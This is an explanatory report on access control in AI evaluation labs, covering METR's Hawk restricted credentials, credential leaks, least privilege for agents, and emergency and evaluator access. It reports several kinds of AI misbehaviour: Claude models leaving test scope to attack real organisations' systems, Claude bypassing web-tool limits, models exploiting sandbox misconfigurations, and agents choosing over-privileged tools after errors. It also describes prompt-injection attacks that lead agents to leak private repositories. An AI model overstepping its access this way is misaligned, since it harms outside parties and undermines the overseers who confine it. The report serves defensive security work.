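Both kinds of separation depend on people using the right identity at the right time. Hawk's *restricted credentials* remove that dependence by giving the run its own identity. At launch, the API server records a signed grant for the run. The runner then receives a token that identifies the run instead of the person and expires after 30 minutes unless renewed.

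According to METR, a restricted run can call only the models it declares. If the task needs earlier transcripts, the researcher lists them in the run's file. The task code reads them through temporary links signed by the API server, and can't query the services that people use to search results. According to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*, the groups protecting the run's output must cover every restriction inherited from its inputs, so that a summary of confidential transcripts doesn't become public by accident.

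If the administrator had launched the coding task this way, the hostile package would have found only a token for one model and one run. It could still have ruined that run's results or wasted credits on that model, but it couldn't have accessed the colleague's scores.

| | User credentials | Restricted credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Token in the runner | The launcher's | The run's own |
| Models that task code can call | Any the launcher may call | Those the run declares |
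| Administrator rights, if an administrator launches the run | Available to task code | Not available |
| Job token for cloud credentials | Not always required by default | Always required |
| The launcher's history of model requests | Readable by task code | Not readable |
| Limits on web search by the model's provider | Not available | Available for strict runs, if the operator turns them on |

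The last row concerns tools that run on the provider's machines. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that all the tasks in a run share one proxy token, so Hawk can't block these tools for one task and allow them for another. A researcher who wants to test one sensitive task offline and another with web search should launch them as separate runs.

Restricted credentials also make records more reliable. The proxy takes the name of the run making a model call from the signed grant, whereas with user credentials it relies on information sent by the runner, which task code could falsify. Hawk's request log also separates the run's requests from those the researcher made personally.

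A scan is a run in which a model reads existing transcripts, for example to look for signs of cheating. Only a model approved as an internal reader may read some private models' transcripts. METR notes that if a scan of these transcripts ran with user credentials, nothing would stop its code from sending them to another model's provider. METR has required restricted credentials for these scans since version 4.3.0 of Hawk, which refuses to launch them otherwise.

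Researchers can limit their own sign-in in a similar way. A *restricted login* on a laptop or development machine lasts at most 12 hours, and its holder can make it read-only. Any run started from a restricted login uses restricted credentials. METR's *CLI Reference* describes a sign-out command that ends the restricted session but leaves the researcher's full login in place, so they don't have to set it up again.

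A run with restricted credentials can still use any other secrets that the lab puts in its runner. Hawk can supply all runs with a default set of environment settings and stored secrets. If an operator left a model provider's key among them, any run could bypass the proxy's checks by calling that provider directly. METR tells operators to look for such keys before they allow restricted logins to start runs. Operators also have to turn on the service that issues the runs' tokens, because it is off by default. They can then make restricted credentials the default for everyone.

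### Deciding which people get access

Hawk gets each group's membership list from the identity provider, but someone still has to decide who should belong and for how long. OpenAI described a tool for this in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), an account of the systems it uses to train its models. Researchers and developers request access through an internal service called AccessManager, and each resource's policy determines who must approve the request. Access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it.

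OpenAI also used GPT-4 to help people find narrower roles. A researcher searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that gave access to it, and people checked the suggestions. OpenAI reasoned that people otherwise choose broad, generic roles. This is a sensible use of a model, since a researcher who needs one dataset can't easily tell which of several hundred roles is the smallest that includes it.

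A lab needs both an approval tool like AccessManager and a token broker like Hawk's. Expiring grants in the approval tool remove permissions that a researcher no longer needs. With only a broker, those permissions accumulate, because the runner renews its 30-minute tokens with the same permissions. But a researcher with three approved roles can still launch a task that needs only one of them, and without a broker, that run gets more access than it needs.

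METR published a newer account in August 2026, after two security incidents. METR sorts its data and credentials into four categories:

1. material it has published
2. unpublished results from public models, and the keys to those models
3. results from private models or with hidden reasoning, and the keys that give access to them
4. highly sensitive information, such as the design of a company's models or their release dates

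METR keeps the last two behind information barriers and tries to inconvenience researchers as little as possible with the first two. It therefore spends most of its effort on the access that could do the most harm.

The categories protect data only if people put it in the right place. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The queries were meant to return only public data, but a bug made unpublished results accessible. The database was not supposed to contain data from private models, but some was there by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it. Any identity with permission to read that database could also have read the sensitive data, although a review of its permissions would have shown access only to the less sensitive category.

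### How much a credential reaches, and for how long

The damage a stolen credential can do depends on what it can reach (its scope) and how long it works (its lifetime). *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published in September 2023 by Hillai Ben-Sasson and Ronny Greenberg of the security company Wiz, describes a leak that shows how much each one matters.

Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub in July 2020, with a link to download them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a signed token that gave access to the whole storage account instead of only the folder with the models. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token also let anyone with the link change and delete files, so an attacker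 could have planted harmful code in the models that other people were downloading.

The token was due to expire in October 2021, but someone renewed it until October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later. Microsoft said that no customer data had been exposed.

A narrower scope would have solved the problem, because a read-only link to the models' folder would have given strangers only what Microsoft wanted them to have, even if it had lasted until 2051. A shorter lifetime would have helped less. With its original expiry date, the token would still have left the backups open to anyone for 442 days, instead of 1,069.

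The key stolen from METR, by contrast, already had a narrow scope. A researcher had built an app for directing AI agents and put it on the internet behind a sign-in page, but a flaw in the code silently turned off the sign-in. In March 2026 an attacker found the app and asked an agent for its model provider's key. The key worked only for public models, because the researcher had no access to sensitive models or data. The attacker still used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

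The researcher's limited identity protected METR's confidential information but not the credits, which the attacker used at an average of about $29,000 worth a day. A key that expired after one day would have prevented 95% of the loss only if the attacker couldn't get the next key. But the attacker had lasting access to the machine, so if it had collected a new key each morning, the attacker could have taken that one too. A spending limit would have worked better, but METR couldn't set one on that key at the time. It has since added spending alerts where it can, shortened the life of credentials and narrowed some permissions.

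Short lifetimes protect against someone who has copied a credential and left, but not against someone who controls the place where renewals arrive. Hostile code in a Hawk runner can use each new token until the run ends. METR's *babysitting evals* explains that a run can wait indefinitely for a person to approve an agent's action, and that Hawk keeps its credentials valid for 30 days by default. Only narrowing the credentials' scope or ending the run early limits what code inside the runner can do.

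### What the limits cost

The lab has to trust the service that issues each narrower identity. Hawk's broker can issue credentials for any run's folder and tokens for any repository the App covers. An optional feature lets people download code through Hawk, and for these downloads the broker relies on the API server to check each request. Anyone in the AWS account with permission to call the broker's function directly can skip that check and get any repository the App can read. METR warns that an automated workflow allowed to call every function in the account could do this.

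Personal database logins let a lab give each analyst only the results that the analyst's groups permit, and they disappear when the identity provider deactivates the person. But the program that copies people and groups into the database can add anyone to any group that Hawk recognises, so it has as much power over those groups as an administrator of the identity provider. METR limits the program's tokens to five minutes, and the database blocks it from granting roles with rights beyond reading. These are good protections, but a small lab where everyone may read everything doesn't need personal logins and can avoid the risk by not using them.

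Expiring tokens can also interrupt research. When a runner has been idle, its first model call may carry an expired token, which the proxy rejects. The first retry can fail too, because renewal happens in the background. According to METR, a researcher who sets the number of retries to zero or one can lose a sample even though the renewal succeeded. Two retries are the minimum, and a slow renewal may need more. METR also tells labs to have their identity provider issue access tokens that last at least 30 minutes, because with shorter ones a runner's calls can fail on every retry.

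Upgrades need more care when several services have to agree on a token's format. An operator who uses restricted credentials must switch to the new format at least 32 minutes before installing version 5.0.0. The switch can take 15 seconds to reach every part of the system, an old token lasts 30 minutes, and services accept it for another 60 seconds after it expires. If the operator installs the new version too soon, the upgraded services will reject tokens still in use.

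If a run's results require a code group that has no members, nobody can read the results, and Hawk's administrators can't override the requirement. METR tells operators to give every named code group at least one member before they start enforcing code access.

For researchers, the main drawback of restricted credentials is having to declare everything a run needs. A researcher who leaves out a model has to add it and resume the run. Restricted mode also lacks a few features, including scans that run while an evaluation is in progress. But Hawk can split a large evaluation across several runners only in restricted mode, so researchers with the biggest jobs have a reason of their own to choose it.

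## AI agents as holders of permissions

An ordinary program uses only the permissions its code calls for, so a lab can work out most of them by reading the code. An AI agent chooses each action as it works and may do the same task differently the next day. Giving each run its own credentials limits what an agent can reach, but the lab still has to decide how much those credentials allow without knowing exactly how the agent will use them.

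### Agents that work for the lab and agents under test

AI safety labs use agents as assistants that write code, launch runs or summarise transcripts. They also test agents to find out what they can do. The same model may be an assistant and a test subject on the same day, so its permissions should depend on its current role.

An agent needs access to the lab's code and data. Parkinson and colleagues describe two ways to provide it. A person can delegate their own access, so that the agent acts in their name, or the lab can give the agent its own identity. Delegation is quicker because the person is already signed in. With a separate identity, the lab can tell from its logs which actions were the agent's, and an administrator can revoke the agent's access without locking out a colleague. Microsoft, in guidance that Parkinson and colleagues cite, recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity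 with a specific scope. On Hawk, a researcher could partly follow this recommendation by working with the agent through a restricted login.

An agent under test needs only what the task provides. It gets its access from whoever builds the test environment, and some of it may not appear in any policy. If the sandbox has an open network connection, the agent can use the internet without an administrator's permission. Tests of dangerous skills also tend to leave out some of the safeguards that customers get. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company does this to measure what the underlying model can do, which is safe only if the environment confines the model. An agent under test should therefore have much less access than the same model has as an assistant.

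### Why agents shouldn't inherit a person's full access

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one GitHub repository. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this task needs two read-only tools in that repository. If the agent signs in with the researcher's older-style token, it can get about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the researcher can access.

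A researcher may hold excess permissions for years without causing harm, because people leave most of them unused. An agent with the same permissions is more likely to use them, because it may try whatever else it can access when the obvious way of doing a task fails.

Agents also read text written by strangers, and a model can follow an instruction in that text as if it came from its user, which security researchers call prompt injection. Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the researcher's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, so a broad token is tempting.

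*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, an agent can open private repositories that the stranger who wrote the injected instruction can't. Checking the agent's credential doesn't stop the attack, because the credential is valid. The paper argues that a system should check every tool call against what the user delegated.

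An agent can ask the user to approve each call, but users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, according to figures that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, but a harmful one would reach a user who is used to accepting them. Agents also work too fast for a colleague to follow. In one of the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

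### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic began that review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox and reached Hugging Face's systems. It examined 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. In six runs, comprising three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, it gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

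Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. It was actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, and neither company knew. When Claude came across real systems, it mostly assumed they were part of the exercise. The false instruction therefore increased the risk to real systems, because it gave Claude a reason to treat them as legitimate targets.

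The tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, which protected Anthropic but not the three organisations. A review of what Claude could do inside Anthropic's own accounts would have found nothing alarming, so a lab should treat internet access as a powerful permission in its own right. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

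The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, and a lab can't rely on an agent to notice a gap in its environment's isolation.

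In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic's later *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope because the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercise. It also adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. When it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A closed network connection would have prevented all four incidents, whether they are seen as operational failures or alignment failures.

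Testers sometimes give agents internet access deliberately, as the UK AI Security Institute used to do as standard in its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard.

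Claude also overstepped in less dramatic work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified every agency involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is an easier decision for a test than for an assistant, which may need the web to look up documentation.

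Anthropic has also added a classifier for cases where someone leaves a connection open by mistake. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A separate search of recent internal tests found that models had made use of configuration mistakes in several sandboxes, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

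### How often agents choose a stronger tool than they need

These incidents show what can happen, but not how often agents use more access than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Parkinson and colleagues cite the paper's finding that 6 of 11 models chose an overly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

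Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three have limited permissions and three have more than the task needs. In one example, the agent has to change who is listed as an employee's manager, either through the personnel system's normal form, which checks and records the change, or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each limited tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count it as a failure if the agent uses a tool with excess permissions before it has tried all three limited ones.

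The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, but did so in 13 tasks after one failure and in 35 after two. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, probably because nothing about these tasks looks harmful. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%.

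A later experiment makes the headline figure less certain. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 544 tasks, including four of the six that had exceeded 30% in the original experiment. Only two of those four exceeded 30% again. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9% and DeepSeek-v3.2 from 31.8% to 18.6%, perhaps because the two teams ran the models differently.

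But the original measure is also lenient, because it doesn't count cases where an agent tries each limited tool once and then switches to a powerful one, even though a second call to any limited tool would have worked. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues counted every use of a powerful tool, five of the eight models used one in more than 60% of tasks. Kimi K2.5's rate rose from 18.0% to 87.3%.

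Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in 7.9% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of all tasks. It usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A lab would probably prefer this behavior from an assistant that can reach its results database, even though a person has to step in.

Both studies used invented tools in short simulations, and models have changed since, so a lab can't assume its own agents will show the same rates. The effect of errors is the most useful result for a lab. In runs without errors, two of the Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. If a lab's limited tools often fail, because a token has expired or a service is busy, its agents may turn to more powerful ones. The lab can prevent this by removing the more powerful tools, provided it knows which ones the task doesn't need.

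### Working out permissions from the assigned task

Administrators can't rewrite a researcher's permissions for every new task, but an AI agent usually receives its task as text, so a program can read the task and choose permissions before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea in September.

Noyan used a dataset of 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. The dataset lists which of 15 permissions each task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions from the task description, and tested it on the other 100. An agent received a permission only if the model predicted it and the agent's department was allowed to have it.

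To measure the remaining danger, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31.

| How the agent gets permissions | Average score | Reduction | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives all 15 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| By department | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| By predicted need | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| By department and predicted need | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

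Limiting permissions by task therefore removed far more access than limiting them by department. The 84.4% reduction somewhat overstates the benefit, because withholding a permission that the task needs also lowers the score. A system that refused everything would achieve a 100% reduction. The baseline agents also held every permission, which a lab that already uses roles wouldn't give them. Compared with agents limited by department, the reduction was 78.3%, which is still large.

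The wrong refusals are the main problem. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the system would be ready for use only if it denied a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and if at least 90% of the permissions it granted were correct, averaged across the permission types. No version met both conditions. Because the test had only 100 tasks, the full system's true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at similar settings.

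A refusal can disable a run's monitor without anyone noticing. An AI safety lab could therefore start by only recording what the access control system would have refused, as Noyan also suggests, and fix the common errors before enforcing the system's decisions.

Some errors came from the list of permissions. Permission to read the database accounted for about a third of the remaining weighted excess because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. No classifier can separate the two while one permission covers both. Splitting "read transcripts" into separate permissions for public and private models would help a lab more than training a better classifier.

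All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment gives no evidence about attacks. Someone who can alter the task description can probably get extra permissions, since the system trusts that text. A long research task may also need something nobody could have foreseen at the start.

### Adjusting permissions during the work

Other systems change an agent's permissions after it has started. Progent narrows them automatically and widens them only with approval, while AgenTRIM restricts which tools an agent can use at each step. These systems can adjust to needs that emerge during a task. But when an agent requests more access, it may already be following a malicious instruction it has read, so the component that grants permissions has to be separate from the agent.

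Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, and it can return permissions early to save some of it.

The cost per minute of the borrowed permissions is

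*s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)*

where *w* is the power of each permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. With one of these present *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

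Suppose an agent that has read public bug reports has to fix a program in a public repository. Read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access also gives the agent a way to send information out, which raises the total to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units. In a simulated example, an agent that read the code first, held write access for only six minutes and then gave up all its permissions used 93 units.

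Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an agent that follows a malicious instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, but the budget doesn't cover a ninth. Its owner then receives a single request for access to 22 more, although the agent's task is to summarise bug reports. The ban on combining access to private code with permission to publish prevents the leak, because the agent is refused permission to publish. The budget alone would not prevent it, since an agent can copy a repository in seconds.

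The simulation illustrates the rules but doesn't show that real agents would respond to prices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of this question in their experiment. They labelled each tool in the 544 tasks with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, without enforcing anything. They also tried instructing the models to use the fewest permissions and to retry limited tools after an error. The table gives results for the five larger models.

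| Model | Used a powerful tool too early: no guidance | Labels | Labels and instruction | Finished without a powerful tool: no guidance | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
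| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly led agents to try the limited tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. Adding the instruction led more of them to finish without a powerful tool, although GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone, one slightly and the other considerably. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't help, so the agents were responding to the labels' content. A lab can add labels and an instruction in an afternoon, but it still needs to block any powerful tool whose use it can't accept.

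Nobody has yet tested whether an enforced budget works better. The proposal's guarantees also hold only if every route to a resource passes through the system that grants permissions. The open connections in Anthropic's tests would have been outside that system, so using them would not have counted against the budget.

### When harmless permissions combine

All these methods evaluate permissions one at a time, but the danger often comes from several together. Reading private transcripts, reading web pages and posting to a public repository are each normal work for an agent. An agent that can do all three can follow an instruction on a web page to publish the transcripts. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing excess permissions doesn't solve the problem when the task requires all three.

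Several agents can together hold a dangerous combination of permissions that none of them holds alone. Suppose one agent summarises confidential transcripts and saves the summaries in a shared folder, and another uses the folder to update the lab's public documentation. Confidential material can then reach the public, even though neither agent can both read the transcripts and publish. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal the problem. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting such accumulated access is one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

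Fewer permissions still help because they leave fewer combinations. An agent with all 15 of Noyan's permissions has 105 possible pairs and 455 groups of three, while an agent with three has only three pairs and one group of three. Noyan's full system granted fewer than three on average, which leaves few enough combinations for a person to check, at least for one agent.

A lab can also forbid specific combinations of permissions. Noyan wrote three such rules, one of which removes web requests from an agent that can read uploaded files. The rules made no difference while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

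Nearly all of this disruption came from applying the rules too early. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair and held both only because its department did. Noyan suggests letting an agent hold both permissions but blocking it from using one after it has used the other. This should avoid nearly all the wrong refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested it, and the system would have to monitor the agent throughout the task.

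An access control system also has to keep a record of what an agent has read. If an agent reads a private file, gives up its access and then asks to publish something, its current permissions look safe, but the file's contents may still be in its working memory. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the restriction last for the whole session and apply it to any agents that the first one starts. This would sometimes block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, and a person would have to approve an exception.

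Session rules can't restrict information once it passes to an unrelated agent, as in the shared folder. The restriction has to stay with the data instead, as it does in Hawk's restricted runs. If the shared folder worked the same way, the documentation agent couldn't open the summaries. This method fails if someone mislabels the original data, or if an agent can save information somewhere that doesn't keep labels.

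The combination objection shows that least privilege isn't enough by itself. But each of the incidents Anthropic described in September involved a single instance of Claude, which didn't try to coordinate with other agents, and an internet connection that should have been closed. A lab with limited time should look for such connections before it works on rules for groups of agents.

### Who is responsible for an agent's access

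Surapani and colleagues divide the parties to an agent's action into layers. The user is the source of authority, and the agent should act only within what the user delegated. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, chooses its tools, provides its credentials, sets its policies and is responsible for its operation. The main agent and any sub-agents plan and carry out the work, but the system shouldn't rely on their judgement about what they are allowed to do. The tools and services carry out the agents' requests and may return text that contains malicious instructions.

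Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why last night's runs failed, and the agent starts a sub-agent to read the logs. The researcher is responsible for deciding whether the agent may see those runs. The lab has to make sure the sub-agent gets permission only to read the logs of those runs. If the lab instead gives every sub-agent a copy of the main agent's credentials, an instruction hidden in a log could cause the sub-agent to use any of them.

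Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside company builds the test. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have checked the network connections before the evaluations and watched the logs more closely, but it treated the fixes as its sole responsibility. Other labs could do the same by trying to reach the internet from inside a supplier's environment before putting a model there.

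## Temporary access for emergencies, outside evaluators and model weights

Some tasks require more access than a lab should include in anyone's everyday role. An engineer may have to read a protected log during an outage, or an outside evaluator may have to study a model before its release. The lab then grants an exception that is supposed to be temporary.

Temporary access often becomes permanent because nothing marks when it should end. After an outage, people keep checking for days whether the repair has held, and the engineer keeps the access in case the fault returns. Emergency grants also tend to be broad, since nobody has time to work out the smallest sufficient permission while runs are failing. A month later, nobody is sure whether the repair depends on the extra access, so removing it looks riskier than leaving it.

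A lab can avoid this by deciding, before it grants access, how that access will end. Suppose a model proxy stops saving exchanges with models one night, and an engineer has to find out why.

| What the grant specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why the proxy stopped saving exchanges |
| Scope | Read that night's stored exchanges, and nothing else |
| Approver | The head of security, who did not make the request |
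| Expiry | Four hours after approval |
| Log | Every file the engineer opens, recorded in an account the engineer can't change |
| Check of removal | Try the old credentials the next morning and confirm that AWS refuses them |

The last row matters because recording an expiry date in a spreadsheet does not remove anyone's access. Even automatic expiry can miss a second permission that the engineer created while holding the first. The same problem can arise when a lab withdraws its bootstrap administrator.

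Hawk's feature for permanently erasing runs has a check of this kind. An operator can turn the feature on for one deletion and off afterwards. According to METR, the API server caches this setting for up to ten seconds, so it may accept a request just after the operator has turned erasure off. The erasing program therefore checks the setting again before it deletes anything. Turning the feature off does not stop an attempt that has already passed this check. If that attempt fails partway, the run's database records can remain after its logs are gone, and the operator has to turn the feature on again to finish the deletion.

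### Hawk's emergency identities

Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is powerful access that a lab keeps for rare situations and logs closely. In Hawk, operators list emergency identities separately for particular resources, including the GitHub App's private key and the bucket that stores exchanges with models. So someone who can read the key in an emergency can't automatically read the exchanges.

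The bucket's policy lets the proxy add files and lets the emergency identities do anything. If the lab turns on the feature that lets people reread their own exchanges, the API server can read the files too. An operator who then uses an AWS debugging tool to open a command line inside the running API server can read everyone's exchanges without being on the emergency list. METR treats the combination of this feature and the debugging tool as a risk that operators accept, and Hawk doesn't prevent it.

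Logs are harder to protect. The proxy's traffic log records the email address, groups and network address of whoever made each model call. Hawk has no emergency list for this log, so anyone whose policies allow reading the account's logs can read it.

Another log shows who read which evaluations in the results database. METR wants only emergency identities to see it, and tried two ways of enforcing this in a test account. It first gave the log a policy that denied access. AWS's logging service accepted the policy but did not apply it to people or roles. METR then encrypted the log with a key of its own, but the service decrypted the log for anyone with permission to read it, even if they could not use the key.

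A deny rule on every other identity does work, as does an organisation-wide rule. METR lists nine actions to deny, seven that read the log and two that download copies from the database's machines. The organisation-wide rule is safer if a lab often creates new roles, because someone could forget to add the deny rule to one of them. Neither rule helps if the lab has already sent the log elsewhere. The monitoring service Datadog can copy every database log in an account, which would let anyone with access to Datadog's logs read this one.

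The lab also needs a record of what people do with emergency access. Someone who opens the bucket directly bypasses the API server, so the server's log won't show it. METR recommends having CloudTrail record each file that anyone reads from the bucket. The API server's log, which covers ordinary reads, lasts only 14 days by default, so a lab that reviewed it once a month would have lost more than half of the month's entries.

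### Being locked out, or keeping a permanent key

A lab can lock itself out of its systems by giving emergency access to too few people. If the only two people with that access are on a plane when the proxy fails, nobody can investigate. A permanent administrator key prevents this, but anyone who steals it has full control until the lab notices.

A lab can reduce both risks by keeping a powerful role in place permanently but making it difficult to enter. The precautions for a bootstrap administrator, such as a hardware key, a second person's approval and short sessions, suit this role too. Access to the role must not depend on systems that are likely to have failed when it is needed. If people can enter it only through the identity provider, they can't use it when the identity provider is down. The same problem arises if the approval has to arrive through a chat service that uses the same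 sign-in.

Some secrets don't need an emergency reader because the lab can replace them. Hawk's optional program for copying staff lists from Okta has stored credentials that operators can overwrite but not read. If something goes wrong, an administrator registers the program again and deletes the old registration. The GitHub App's key can also be replaced. METR tells operators to create a second key, store it, wait five minutes for the token broker to pick it up and then delete the first. Replacing the key would also be sensible after every emergency in which a person read it, since removing that person's access doesn't affect a copy they kept. Stored exchanges can't be replaced, so the lab does need someone who can read them in an emergency.

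METR's experiments with the database log show why a lab should test these arrangements. An administrator who read the first policy would have thought it protected the log, but it had no effect.

A useful drill would test whether the emergency route works and whether it refuses people who shouldn't have access. Two people could pretend that the identity provider has failed, use the emergency route to read a dummy secret, and time how long it takes. Someone outside the drill should receive an alert. Afterwards, the two should try their expired credentials, and a colleague who isn't on the emergency access list should attempt the same read. The lab should repeat the drill whenever someone on the list leaves, because otherwise it may discover only during an outage that no one remaining knows the hardware key's PIN.

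### What Anthropic gave METR

Outside evaluators need exceptions that last much longer than an outage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Most AI developers have the same problem. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

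METR's team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. A list of the team's permissions would therefore understate what its members can learn.

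Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation.

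The older terms for outside evaluators were much more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR also saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

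More access did not let METR publish more of its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, but having conclusions from an independent organisation is better than having only Anthropic's. An agreement with evaluators should specify separately what information they may see and what they may publish.

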